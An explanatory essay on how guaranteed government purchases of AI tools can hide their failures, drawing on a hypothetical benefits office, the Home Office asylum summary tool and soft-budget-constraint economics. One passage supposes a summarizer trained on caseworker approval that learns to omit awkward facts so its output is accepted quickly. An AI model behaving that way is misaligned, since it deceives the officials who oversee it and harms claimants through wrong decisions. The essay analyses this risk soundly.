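# Guaranteed public procurement and the loss of feedback on AI system failures

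## What is guaranteed government demand, and how might it hide failures?

Guaranteed government demand means public purchases that a supplier can expect to continue whether or not its product works well. Governments create this demand because a long commitment can lower the price, one supplier is easier to manage than five, and some industries would disappear without a public customer. Governments now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems under similar arrangements. A developer that is sure of its sales has less reason to fix faults, and it may never learn about some of them.

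### One summary in fifty

A hypothetical benefits office decides 1,000 claims a week. It has bought an AI tool that summarizes each claimant's file in one page for the caseworker. One summary in fifty contains a wrong fact, or 20 a week. In one of them, a man whose employer laid him off is listed as having resigned, and the office's rules withhold payment from people who resign.

Suppose caseworkers open the full file in one case out of five and so catch four of the 20 errors. They usually correct the error and go on to the next claim, because the fault form takes ten minutes and nobody has ever replied to one. Suppose one of the four is reported anyway. The form goes to the office's own help desk, where a technician closes the ticket as "corrected by user".

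The other 16 errors pass through. Many change nothing. Some give claimants too much money, and few of them will report it. The man who lost his job gets a refusal letter. He knows the reason in it is false, but he has never heard of the summary and assumes a caseworker misread his form. If he appeals, an appeals officer checks the original file, reverses the decision and records a caseworker's mistake.

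At the end of the year, a contract manager who has never processed a claim decides whether to renew. She has the invoices, a figure for hours saved, the tool's uptime record and about 50 closed tickets for 52,000 summaries. The tickets suggest an error rate of 0.1%, a twentieth of the real rate. Replacing the tool would also require a new tender and months of retraining, so she renews the contract. The supplier's engineers have not seen any of the tickets.

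The Home Office, the British interior ministry, runs a similar tool called Asylum Case Summarisation. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to condense asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. During the 2024 pilot, specialists read every summary before any official used it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The evaluators found no effect on the quality of decisions. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they judged faulty, so the comparison is little evidence of how uncaught errors affect decisions.

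After the tool went into general use in April 2026, specialists checked only a small sample of its summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) cites official disclosures showing that 139 of 203 checked summaries passed and 45 failed, with the other 19 unexplained. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the checked share at 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The 22% failure rate is well above the pilot's 9%, but the two groups of specialists applied different criteria, so the rates are not exactly comparable.

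Officials can report a bad summary to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth estimates that the Home Office handled about 70,000 cases in that time. If each case had one summary, and only 9% were bad, as in the pilot, officials reported roughly one bad summary in 900. That is far below the rate in the invented office, which had one report for every 20 errors.

Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, wrote in the parliamentary answer *Asylum* that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, so the summary is only an aid. If they do, its errors matter much less. The case also differs from the invented one in an important way, because the Home Office developed the tool itself, on a GPT-4-based model, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. It is therefore evidence of how news of errors gets lost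 inside an agency, but not of how a contractor behaves once its sale is guaranteed.

### Forms of guaranteed demand

Guarantees differ in what binds the buyer to the supplier. The strongest is a legal duty to buy from one source. For example, US federal agencies must buy certain supplies from nonprofits that employ people who are blind or have severe disabilities, and need an exception to buy them elsewhere.

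A minimum purchase commitment is weaker because it ends once the government has paid for a stated quantity. The contract may also require the product to pass an acceptance test before the government has to pay. The minimum can be far smaller than the contract ceiling, which is the most that may be spent under the contract, so a contract with a large headline value may commit the government to very little.

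The third form is a follow-on award without competition. An agency holds one contest and then orders the next version directly from the winner. US law allows this for defence prototypes if the original award was competitive and the supplier completed the prototype successfully, so performance counts at the start but may count for less later. The fourth form is a long agency-wide agreement, in which one contract covers every office for years. The agency often promises few orders, but it builds its training, data formats and security approvals around the product, and individual offices lose the habit of choosing for themselves.

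The last kind is only an expectation of renewal, which no contract states. It rests on custom and on switching costs, meaning everything a buyer must spend or give up to replace a supplier.

This ranking is based on law, and the order can be reversed in practice. An office whose records exist only in one supplier's format may be less free to switch suppliers than an office with a small purchase commitment. Both are examples of captive procurement, in which a rule, a contract or the cost of changing makes it impractical for the public buyer to use another supplier. Legal commitments can also be less binding than they appear, since the US government can end most of its contracts at its own convenience and a legislature can cut a budget. Even the firmest guarantee is therefore an expectation, and the supplier's behaviour depends on how strong that expectation is. The expectation will matter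 most to a dependent supplier, a firm that earns a large share of its revenue from government customers. A related idea in economics, the soft budget constraint, concerns organisations that expect a rescue if they spend more than they earn.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how an organisation finds out that its work has got worse. Customers can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit gets a manager's attention because it costs the organisation money, but a drop in sales doesn't show why customers left. Customers who complain explain what is wrong, but complaining takes effort.

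Hirschman started from the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways did not improve when trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. He argued that the trucks had drawn away the shippers who cared most about good service and would otherwise have fought for it. Because the railway could fall back on public money, losing these customers hardly hurt it, and its managers no longer had to deal with their complaints. Hirschman thought that many comfortable monopolies work this way and can be content to lose their most critical customers, since those who remain ask less of them. He saw the same danger in public schools when the most demanding parents move their children to private ones.

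For an AI supplier with assured government sales, the equivalent would be a city that tests a tool carefully, finds it inadequate and stops using it. The supplier loses only a small account, but that customer was the one best able to describe the fault.

Hirschman's argument supports two opposite predictions about complaints when customers cannot leave. A captive agency might complain more than a free one, because complaining is its only option. It might also complain less, because a complaint carries most weight when the supplier fears losing the customer, and people who expect no result tend to stop complaining. Hirschman also believed that a firm recovers best with a mixture of alert customers, who react early, and inert ones, whose steady payments give it time to fix problems. This is an argument for guaranteed demand, since a supplier with a few years of assured income can afford repairs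 that a supplier worried about its survival cannot, but it still needs someone to tell it what is broken.

### Who is captive

A shopper pays for a product, uses it and is affected by the result. In government purchasing, an agency pays for the product, an official uses it and a member of the public is affected by the result. Each may be stuck with the product for a different reason.

The agency controls the money and signs the renewal, but rules or switching costs may keep it from changing vendors. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) described US states waiting for the consulting firm Deloitte to repair computer systems for public benefits. The states lost time and money because they depended on Deloitte, but people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, faced a greater risk. They were not party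 to the contracts and could lose health care and food while the states waited.

Officials rarely choose the tool, but they decide how far to trust it. Commenting on an Ada Lovelace Institute study of AI transcription in British social work, the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026) noted that some staff spend an hour checking the AI's notes while others skim them in minutes. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice*, written by the study's researchers, describes their work with 17 local authorities and mentions one tool that 85 authorities were using, so the same flaw could affect many places at once. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes in AI-generated notes. That gives them a strong reason to look for errors and,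 arguably, a reason to keep quiet about one that got through.

Checking also takes staff. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department said cuts make it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Officials who notice errors sometimes report them by another route. A member of Congress said that some employees of the US veterans' department had described claims-processing technology producing incorrect information (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Those reports are voice in Hirschman's sense, though they reached a legislator and not necessarily an engineer.

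People affected by an AI system's output have no contract to cancel and may not know there is anything to complain about. Asylum seekers in Britain can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the AI summary of it, and Illingworth quotes a minister's statement that they "are not specifically told" about the AI. The people who best know the facts therefore have the least influence over the purchase, and the buyer may know almost nothing about individual errors.

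### What a buyer can and cannot notice

Even an attentive buyer who was free to leave would miss some faults. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished qualities that a customer can inspect before buying from those that only use reveals. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after using the product. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that the customer is still worried after the repair and the bill.

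*ForgeSystem* (2026), a proposal for producing goods to order with AI agents, applies the same division to what AI systems make. Staff in the benefits office can judge the tool's speed and the clarity of its prose within a day, but only a caseworker who opens the file can judge its accuracy. For everyone else, including the contract manager, accuracy is a credence quality. Omissions are even harder to detect, since a reader has to know what the summary should include. Illingworth reports that the Home Office's own checkers score whether a summary leaves out the most important facts, but that a low score on that point alone cannot make the summary fail.

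Satisfaction with an AI system is a poor substitute for checking its output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people enjoyed an AI search tool more than the alternative even when their decisions were less accurate. Private users are not obviously more careful than officials. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of taking legal advice from AI and found that most did not mention verifying the advice before acting on it. Some users may have checked without mentioning it, but the finding counts against assuming that customers in an open market are vigilant.

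The effect of guaranteed demand also depends on the kind of failure. An unreliable system often fails at its intended task, while a misaligned system pursues something other than what its developer or user intends, sometimes while appearing to work well. The invented tool is unreliable. Its mistakes are scattered, so a large enough random sample of files would give the true error rate. Suppose instead that the supplier had trained it on caseworkers' approval, and it had come to produce summaries that left out awkward facts and that caseworkers accepted quickly. Complaints would fall and ratings would rise. More feedback of that sort would make the system worse, and a customer's freedom to leave would do little good because the customer would be pleased. Guaranteed demand is therefore a more natural explanation for unrepaired unreliability than for hidden misalignment, which can go unnoticed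 in any market.

### The claim in four links

The claim that guaranteed demand hides AI failures depends on four links, and a break in any one of them weakens or defeats it.

1. Purchases do not respond to failures. The link breaks if the agency withholds payment after a failed acceptance test, or really does cancel.
2. The supplier therefore has less reason to repair failures. This is doubtful where a developer sells the same model to private customers who can walk away, or where assured income pays for repairs that the developer wanted to make anyway.
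3. The supplier also hears of fewer failures. A firm can be eager to repair its product and still not know what is wrong with it, so this link needs its own evidence. The evidence has to compare captive buyers with free ones: an insurance company using the invented tool might miss the same 16 errors a week, and the guarantee would not be to blame for those.
4. Nothing else fills the gap. *ForgeSystem* lists several things that could, among them entry requirements, reputation, and certification against a standard. Auditors, courts and journalists can also find what customers miss.

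Outsiders filled part of the gap in the asylum case. Open Rights Group spent six months investigating, and Illingworth counts eleven parliamentary questions and ten freedom of information requests, five of which the government refused because of cost. This work brought the failed checks to public attention about six months after the tool went into general use.

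## What does research on soft budget constraints say about suppliers that cannot fail?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied organisations that cannot fail, starting with state firms in socialist Hungary. The Hungarian government told these firms to earn a profit and rewarded managers who did, but it never let a chronic loss-maker close. A firm in trouble got a subsidy, a tax concession or a new loan. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, meaning that the firm expects a rescue if its spending exceeds its income. Hirschman's Nigerian railway also had one. An organisation with a hard budget constraint must shrink or close if its losses persist.

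### From Hungarian factories to a general theory

Kornai first used the idea to explain shortages. A manager who does not fear losses will buy steel or labour at almost any price, so demand keeps growing and goods run out. Gérard Roland, an economist who later wrote with Kornai, thought this was the first systematic account of how a socialist economy really worked. In an appreciation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), he wrote that earlier research on planning had little to do with what planners did. Socialist economies were the extreme case, but in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986), Kornai also saw symptoms of the problem in mixed economies, where private firms and the state both play a large part.

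*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extended the concept to market economies. It describes an organisation, such as a factory, bank, hospital or town, and a supporting organisation willing to cover some or all of its deficit. A lender may do this in the hope of recovering part of an earlier loan, while a government may want to save jobs or stop one failure from causing others. Officials may also be protecting themselves. In a model by the economist Sergei Guriev, the state penalises bureaucrats when a state firm fails, so Guriev expects them to favour such firms over private competitors. An official who chose a software supplier is in a similar position if replacing it would look like admitting a mistake.

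Managers' expectations matter most. A firm that counts on a subsidy may already be careless even if it has never received one, but a bailout that nobody foresaw cannot have influenced earlier decisions. Kornai and his co-authors argued that managers who expect a rescue put less effort into cutting costs and are slower to drop failing products or develop new ones. They also spend more of their time on the officials who can help them and less on their customers. For an AI supplier, that would mean good relations with the contract manager and little contact with caseworkers.

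### Why nobody believes the threat to stop

A government could try to avoid this by announcing that it will never rescue anyone. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained why people may not believe such an announcement, even from a lender that cares only about profit. The example that follows illustrates their argument with invented numbers.

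An entrepreneur asks a bank for 100 for a project. She knows whether the project is quick or slow, but the bank does not. A quick project finishes in one period and returns 140. A slow one has returned nothing by then and needs another 100, after which the bank can expect to get 130. Since the first 100 is already gone, the bank compares only the second 100 with the 130, sees a gain of 30 and continues. Over the whole project it spends 200, gets back 130 and loses 70. The bank would have refused the project at the start if it had known it was slow, but stopping halfway would lose 100 instead of 70.

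The bank is right to ignore money it cannot recover, so it keeps funding the slow project. The entrepreneur gains salary or reputation from a finished project but would be worse off with one that stopped halfway. She applies because she can work out that the bank will continue. Suppose ten people apply, eight with quick projects and two with slow ones. The bank earns 320 on the eight and loses 140 on the two. It still makes 180, so it keeps lending, but it would have made 320 if the other two had not applied. It can threaten to cut off slow projects, but those two applicants won't believe it.

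Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading the money among several lenders. Suppose the first bank has only 100, so a slow project must get its second 100 from another bank. The second bank would refuse, even though finishing is worth 130, because the project's value depends on how well the first bank supervises it.

Suppose the finished project sells for 200 if it succeeds and is worthless if it fails. Close supervision costs the first bank 30 and raises the chance of success from 45% to 80%. A bank that owns the whole project will supervise, because the extra 35 percentage points are worth 70. Its expected return is 160 minus the 30 for supervision, which is the 130 in the example.

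With two banks, the second must be repaid from the same 200. If it trusted the first bank to supervise, it would ask for 125 on success, because an 80% chance of 125 just covers its loan. That leaves 75 for the first bank. The extra 35 percentage points are now worth only about 26 to the first bank, less than the 30 that supervision costs, so it will not supervise. The second bank cannot observe this, but it can predict it. An unsupervised project is worth 90, less than the 100 the second bank needs, so it refuses to lend. The project stops, and an entrepreneur who foresees this never applies.

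Splitting the money makes a difference only in a middle range of cases. Both systems will complete a half-finished project that is worth completing even without close supervision, and both will stop one that isn't worth completing on any terms. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason for the same result, which is that it is harder to get all the lenders to agree to a rescue when there are more of them.

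A government is likely to be softer than the single bank. If it values a project's jobs at 20, it will pay another 100 to finish the project even if the return is only 90. It can also nearly always find the money. It could threaten to punish the entrepreneur, but Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the threat is not very credible if the government needs her to finish the work. Threatening a software supplier is no more credible when no one else understands the half-built system.

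In procurement, the closest equivalent to a second bank is a legislature that must approve funding each year and has not been closely involved in the project. It will find it easier than the agency that has spent two years on the system to refuse further funding. A multi-year commitment removes that annual check.

But the threat to stop funding can also deter slow projects, including some of the best. Suppose a capable entrepreneur can choose between a quick project that gains 40 and a two-period project that costs 200 and returns 260, for a gain of 60. If she can't rely on small lenders for the second period, she will choose the quick one. Dewatripont and Maskin showed that an economy can settle into having either small banks and short projects or large banks and long ones. The second pattern can leave everyone better off, even after the losses on bad projects. They suggested that this might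 help explain why German and Japanese companies seemed to plan further ahead than American and British ones, though they called the model highly stylised.

The best argument for long public commitments in the soft-budget literature is that they give suppliers time to make slow repairs. A supplier that could lose its contract at every annual review has little reason to start a repair that takes two years, such as rebuilding the data it uses to train and test a system. Hirschman's inert customers, who are slow to leave when quality declines, give a firm time in the same way.

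### Who admits that a project is failing

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the bank learns by itself whether a project is good once it has lent the money. In a model by Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu (1998), the project's manager finds out first and can keep quiet about it. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, give a compact version of this model with a research stage and a development stage.

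In this example, research costs 20 and development costs 80. At the start, nobody knows whether the project is cheap or expensive. A cheap project is complete after those two stages and is expected to earn 130. An expensive one needs another 100 to earn the same. The innovator learns which kind she has during research, when only 20 has been spent, but the investors still do not know.

If there are many investors, the innovator expects them to refuse the last 100. She gains nothing from an unfinished project, so she stops at once and the investors lose 20. If the state is the only investor, she expects it to pay, so she says nothing and takes the 80 for development and later the last 100. The state loses 70.

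Of the theories of soft budgets, this one is the closest to the problem of lost feedback. An innovator who expects support has no reason to reveal bad news when acting on it would cost the least. Similarly, an AI developer whose early tests show that a tool will never reach the promised accuracy may have little reason to withdraw if it expects the agency to pay for every extension.

A state that cannot stop bad projects later has to try to screen them out at the start. It consults experts and holds committee meetings, which cost money and delay good projects along with bad ones. Private investors rely less on screening because they can start more projects and drop those that disappoint. Screening works better when more is already known about the technology. Maskin and Xu contrast Soviet aerospace, where engineers already understood the physics, with Soviet computing, where the science was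 new and the country fell behind. Two industries are limited evidence, and Western export controls also held back Soviet computing. The distinction still matters for AI, because it is hard to tell from a written specification what a language model will get wrong in a particular office. A long review before signing a contract is therefore a weak substitute for being able to end the project later.

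However, a credible threat can also lead managers to hide failures. Maskin and Xu also describe work by Aghion, Bolton and Fries (1996) on insolvent banks. If regulators dismiss the manager of every bank that needs help, managers hide their losses by extending loans that borrowers will never repay. If regulators never dismiss anyone, managers exaggerate the losses to get more money. Aghion, Bolton and Fries proposed that the government buy the bad loans at prices set so that managers would gain nothing by misreporting them.

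Their argument complicates the claim that guaranteed demand hides failures. A supplier that will lose its contract after one serious fault has equally strong reasons to prevent faults and to conceal any it missed. A supplier with a secure contract can be more candid because it risks less by disclosing a fault. Which effect is larger depends on whether the buyer could have found the fault without the supplier's help. Buyers often cannot do so when the fault is in a credence quality, such as the accuracy of a summary.

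Maskin and Xu cite Schmidt (1996), who argued that a government that knows too much about a firm's costs will find it hard to refuse support, and that privatisation helps partly because it leaves the government less well informed. An agency that knows $2 million would repair its supplier's system is under more pressure to pay than one that knows only that the system has missed its target. A buyer that learns of a fault may respond by paying the supplier more, and a supplier that expects this has less reason to prevent the next fault. This does not mean that agencies should avoid learning about failures.

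### When an agency will renew

These models concern loans and investments. The following rule is only an illustration of how similar reasoning applies to a contract renewal. An agency keeps a failing supplier as long as the net gain from the best rival is smaller than the switching cost. If the two suppliers charge the same price and differ only in how many errors they make, the largest gap in quality that the agency will tolerate is

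*tolerated gap in errors per year = switching cost ÷ (cost of one error × years in the new contract)*

In the hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers missed 16 errors a week, or 832 a year. Suppose an uncaught error costs $100 on average, the next contract runs for three years, and changing suppliers would cost $150,000. The tolerated gap is then 500 errors a year. A rival that prevented 400 of the 832 would save $120,000 over three years, not enough to justify the change. If proprietary file formats and retraining raise the switching cost to $300,000, the tolerated gap becomes 1,000 errors a year, and even a rival that made no errors would save too little to justify switching.

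The agency may be right to stay each time, since switching has a real cost. But the supplier can also estimate that cost, so it knows roughly how far it can fall behind its rivals before it loses the contract. It also knows that anything that makes leaving more expensive will let it fall further behind. A legal duty to buy from one source has the same effect as an unlimited switching cost.

The calculation also assumes that the agency knows how many errors the system makes. The contract manager in the example has seen about 50 tickets in a year. If she takes these for all the errors, she will think that a perfect rival would save only $15,000 over three years, and she will renew whenever switching would cost more than that. Her office is then as unlikely to switch as one with a far higher switching cost. The loss of feedback and the guarantee of continued sales therefore reinforce each other,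 and an office that could easily switch may stay because it does not know how many errors the system makes.

Good alternatives make rescue less likely. In a model by Berglöf and Roland (1998), which Maskin and Xu also describe, a bank stops rescuing old projects when new ones are good enough, because the money for each rescue could earn more in a new project. AI systems have improved quickly, so a rival may pass the agency's threshold well before a long contract ends. The agency would still have to test both systems to find out, and a long contract gives it little reason to do so.

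### Rescue and guarantee compared

Unlike a rescue, which comes after losses and buys only the firm's survival, a purchase guarantee is made in advance and gets the government a product, often at a lower price. Kornai and colleagues exclude paid insurance from their concept of a soft budget constraint because a firm that makes a claim is only receiving what it paid for. By the same reasoning, a supplier that gave a discount in return for a three-year commitment does not have a soft budget constraint. It can still go bankrupt if its costs exceed the agreed price.

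The second difference is the incentive to save money. A firm that expects others to cover its deficit gains little from cutting costs, but a supplier with guaranteed sales at a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves. The prediction of waste therefore does not carry over to such a supplier and may even be reversed. Its savings may still harm users, because the easiest way to save may be to neglect testing, support and the repair of faults, and a buyer that cannot judge accuracy won't notice.

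Other predictions still apply. An agency that has paid for half a system will find it hard to stop, whether or not anyone calls the next payment a rescue. A supplier that expects each stage to lead to another has little reason to admit early that the project is failing. If one official decides on the renewal while hundreds of others use the product, the supplier will want to please the official who decides. This pressure may be greater than in Kornai's factories, because the people an AI system affects are often neither its buyers nor its users. The predictions about shortage have no clear counterpart, since a guaranteed sale gives a supplier no reason to ignore what its inputs cost.

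A guarantee can also become a soft budget constraint if the agency agrees to pay the supplier's costs whatever they are, or raises a fixed price each time the supplier overspends. The same happens when a government keeps a company in business because it cannot do without the product. People now debate whether this could happen with the largest AI developers. The softness of the constraint depends on what the supplier expects, so a contract with strict penalties is still soft if the agency has always waived them.

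### Evidence from transition economies

After 1989, governments across eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union withdrew support from thousands of state firms at different speeds, so economists could compare firms with softer and harder budgets. Djankov and Murrell (2002), in *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition*, combined 31 statistical analyses of soft budgets from 11 studies. Most used growth in sales or productivity to measure how well a firm had adapted to the market.

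Firms with harder budgets did better in the studies Djankov and Murrell combined. The combined test statistic was 8.44, and anything above about 2 is conventionally considered statistically significant. It fell to 6.81 when they gave more weight to studies that had tried to separate cause from effect. The same weighting lowered the statistic for the former Soviet republics from 4.17 to 2.26, which is much weaker evidence.

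The direction of the relationship is fairly clear, but its strength is less so. Djankov and Murrell also calculated that the average correlation between hard budgets and performance, after allowing for other differences between firms, was 0.027 in eastern Europe and 0.065 in the former Soviet republics, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The hardness of a firm's budget therefore explained well under 1% of the remaining variation in performance. But some individual studies found effects that would matter a great deal to an economy. One estimated that soft budgets reduced Bulgarian firms' growth by 3 percentage points a year between 1992 and 1995, and another found that labour productivity grew 6% less in Russian firms that received soft financing.

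None of these figures fully establishes that the expectation of rescue causes poor performance. Governments rescue firms that are doing badly, so rescues and poor performance would occur together even if the expectation of rescue did no harm. Djankov and Murrell judged that no study had fully solved this problem.

The measures of softness are also rough. The theory concerns what managers expect to happen if their firm gets into trouble, but most researchers could only count the subsidies, tax arrears or bank loans that a firm had already received. Some of that money went to profitable firms, for example to compensate them for price controls. A survey of 249 privatised Mongolian enterprises came closest to measuring these expectations. The researchers asked managers how much of a sudden loss of revenue the government would make up if the firm might otherwise have to lay off workers. About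 73% expected nothing, while 14% expected the government to cover at least half. Among firms still mostly owned by the central government, that second share was 31%.

These answers show that not every firm with ties to the state feels safe. Most of the managers did not, and even among firms with majority state ownership, slightly more than half expected no help at all. Government suppliers probably do not all feel safe either, so a researcher would have to ask them how secure they feel.

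Li and Liang (1998) directly studied how managers respond to losses, using data on 681 Chinese enterprises from 1980 to 1994. According to Djankov and Murrell, Li and Liang identified three decisions that contributed to the losses: employing people who added nothing to output, paying bonuses above the official limit, and investing in projects with poor returns. Excess bonuses accounted for 39% of total losses. Without the inefficient investments, the average profit margin would have risen from minus 8.7% to plus 2.3%. Li and Liang found that firms that were losing money did not cut back on any of the three.

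This is good evidence that managers can see a problem without changing what they do, since the Chinese managers could see the losses in their own accounts. An AI supplier with an assured contract might have a complete list of its errors and still repair few of them. Better reporting alone would then achieve little. But the study does not show whether soft budgets make firms less likely to discover their problems.

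Product quality is more relevant here than bonuses, but there is less evidence on it. *Competition and Enterprise Performance in Transition Economies from a Cross-Country Survey* (Carlin, Fries and colleagues, 2001) used a survey of about 3,300 firms in 25 countries. It found that soft budgets had a broadly negative effect on restructuring and on growth over three years. State-owned firms had also developed significantly fewer new products. However, state ownership is not the same as a soft budget, and among older firms ownership had no significant relationship with overall performance.

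The same survey gives some support to the argument that security helps. Firms that reported some market power increased their sales faster than those with none, though pressure from competitors also mattered. Carlin and colleagues found a similar pattern in decisions to develop and improve products, but for cost-cutting, market power was simply harmful. A firm may therefore need some protection to be able to invest in a better product and some competition to make it do so, which fits Dewatripont and Maskin's warning about short-term projects.

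Frydman, Hessel and Rapaczynski (2000) studied Czech, Hungarian and Polish firms. According to Djankov and Murrell's summary, they found that hardening a firm's budget constraint made it more cost-efficient but did not lead to the kind of restructuring that raises revenue. If that result holds generally, the threat of failure does more to reduce waste than to make firms produce what customers want. For an AI supplier, that threat would be more likely to make the service cheaper than to make it more accurate.

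### Evidence from hospitals

Sales and productivity are weak evidence that a product works, particularly when customers have no alternative. Hospitals are a better comparison because patients cannot easily judge the care they receive, much of the funding is public, and researchers can measure some of the results by counting deaths.

Mark Duggan's *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000) studied California's decision to pay hospitals extra if they treated a large share of poor patients. Private hospitals, both for-profit and nonprofit, competed for the most profitable of these patients. Public hospitals responded much less. When public hospitals received more money, the local governments that owned them cut their own subsidies by about the same amount. The soft budget constraint had weakened both the penalty for doing badly and the reward for doing well, because the owner that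 covered a hospital's deficits also took its gains.

Duggan found no sign that the extra spending had improved the health of poor patients. Public hospitals had little reason to respond to the incentive, and private hospitals responded to the payment without producing better care. An agency that pays an AI supplier for each summary could likewise get more summaries but no fewer mistakes.

In *The Effect of Soft Budget Constraints on Access and Quality in Hospital Care* (2009), Yu-Chu Shen and Karen Eggleston estimated how far US hospitals could expect a bailout and compared this with the services they offered and their patients' survival. Contrary to the usual prediction, hospitals with softer budgets were less likely to close safety-net services, which often lose money, and death rates among their elderly heart attack patients appeared to be lower.

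Shen and Eggleston's explanation is that a hospital under financial pressure cuts costs, and some of the cuts damage aspects of care that no contract can specify. They presented their figures as a first estimate and measured softness indirectly, so the result does not establish that soft budgets save lives. It does show that a supplier can be financially secure and still provide good service, at least where the staff have professional reasons to care about quality and outsiders count the deaths. An AI supplier may meet the first of these conditions but seldom meets the second, because nobody keeps a comparable count of wrong summaries.

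Neither hospital study recorded whether staff noticed or reported their own mistakes, and the studies of transition economies generally did not look for faults at all. This research provides moderate evidence for the second of the four links, that organisations sure of support have less reason to correct what is going wrong, though the hospital results show that this is not always so. There is a model by Qian and Xu but almost no data for the third link, that these organisations also hear of fewer failures.

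## Do firms with assured government sales do less to improve their products?

The Hungarian factories Kornai studied expected someone to cover their losses. Most companies that sell to governments have no such protection, but some are fairly sure of their next order. Economists have measured how much these companies invest, invent and sell, and their results seem to conflict. Government sales led firms to invest less in one study and to spend more of their own money on research in another.

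### Firms with the government as a main customer

US law requires companies to disclose their major customers. Cohen, Coval and Malloy (2014), in *Mini West Virginias*, used these disclosures to find companies whose major customers were government bodies. The title compares these companies to US states that rely on government spending.

Cohen and colleagues found that government-linked firms invested less in physical and intellectual capital and that their sales grew more slowly afterwards. A simple comparison with other companies would prove little, since a firm in a declining industry might both invest less and turn to the government for sales. They therefore used bid protests, in which a losing bidder formally challenges a contract award. A protest can delay or overturn an award because the agency broke a procedural rule, so it can change a firm's government sales for reasons largely unrelated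 to the firm's own plans.

This supports the claim that assured demand gives a supplier less reason to improve. But a firm with steady orders for the same product may not need new factories, and its sales will grow slowly if its main customer's budget does. Both can happen even if the product doesn't get worse. Protests also arise mostly where firms have competed for an award, so they may be little evidence about a supplier that has no rival.

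### Spending on research to win a later order

Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, found that some government contracts lead firms to do more research at their own expense. They use "guaranteed demand" to mean an unwritten promise that if a firm does well in government-funded research, it will get the order to produce the result without another competition. This is narrower than assured sales because the firm still has to earn the order.

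Cioaca's dissertation, *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation* (2025), which includes a detailed version of the joint study, gives the example of NASA's lunar lander. In April 2020 NASA gave SpaceX, Blue Origin and Dynetics contracts worth $1 billion to start developing one. A year later it chose only SpaceX for the next stage, worth $2.9 billion. The other two protested without success, and in July 2021 Blue Origin also offered to spend up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander. Cioaca argues that Blue Origin made the offer because success in development would have all but guaranteed it billions of dollars in later orders.

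To see whether other firms behave like this, Belenzon and Cioaca matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts from 1980 to 2015 to 4,520 listed US companies. Agencies may favour companies that are already expanding their research, or support those in trouble, so a simple comparison of firms with and without research contracts could mislead. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore predicted each firm's research contracts from events outside its control, such as the gap between the budget an agency requested and the budget Congress gave it. An agency with an unexpected surplus can award more research contracts, whatever its suppliers had planned.

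By this method, an extra $10 million in government research contracts led the average firm to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research and development (R&D). The firm also employed 12% more renowned scientists (those listed in a long-running biographical directory) and published 3% more scientific papers. The contracts had no clear effect on patents.

The spending figure depends heavily on the method. Without correction, the same data imply only about $0.4 million of extra spending for every $10 million in contracts. Cioaca attributes the difference to agencies directing contracts to firms or fields in difficulty, which would hide the true effect. Lichtenberg's (1988) study of 169 contractors, which Cioaca summarises, gives some support to the larger figure. It found that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts led to 54 cents of company-funded R&D.

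The end of the Cold War provided another test because it moved government money between industries for political reasons. Firms in industries that received more research contracts published more papers and employed more renowned scientists, but their total R&D spending did not change. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shift towards science than for a rise in spending.

Contracts don't state the promise of later orders, so Belenzon and Cioaca had to infer its influence by comparing firms and agencies. Research contracts increased publications at large firms, which are more likely to have factories, but not at small ones. Publications also increased with contracts from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, which award at least half of their production contracts without competition. They did not increase with contracts from DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, which mostly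 buys research and has almost no production orders to promise.

Investors also seem to believe in the promise. Cioaca used share price movements when agencies announced research contracts to estimate that such a contract was worth, on average, 19 times its own potential revenue.

### How a promised order can buy better quality for less

Belenzon and Cioaca also modeled when the promise is a good bargain for the government. Two firms compete to design a prototype. The government can see which prototype is better, but not how hard each firm worked, so it offers a prize instead of paying for effort. Several producers then bid to make the product. The producer with the lowest cost wins and receives a price equal to the second-lowest cost.

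Suppose the prize is 40 and two producers each have a cost that could fall anywhere between 60 and 120. The higher of the two costs will be 100 on average, so the government expects to pay 140: 40 for the research and 100 for production.

Now suppose the government promises the production contract to the winner of the research contest in return for a single payment. If the winner cannot manufacture anything, the promise makes no difference. The winner hires the cheaper producer for 100 and keeps 40.

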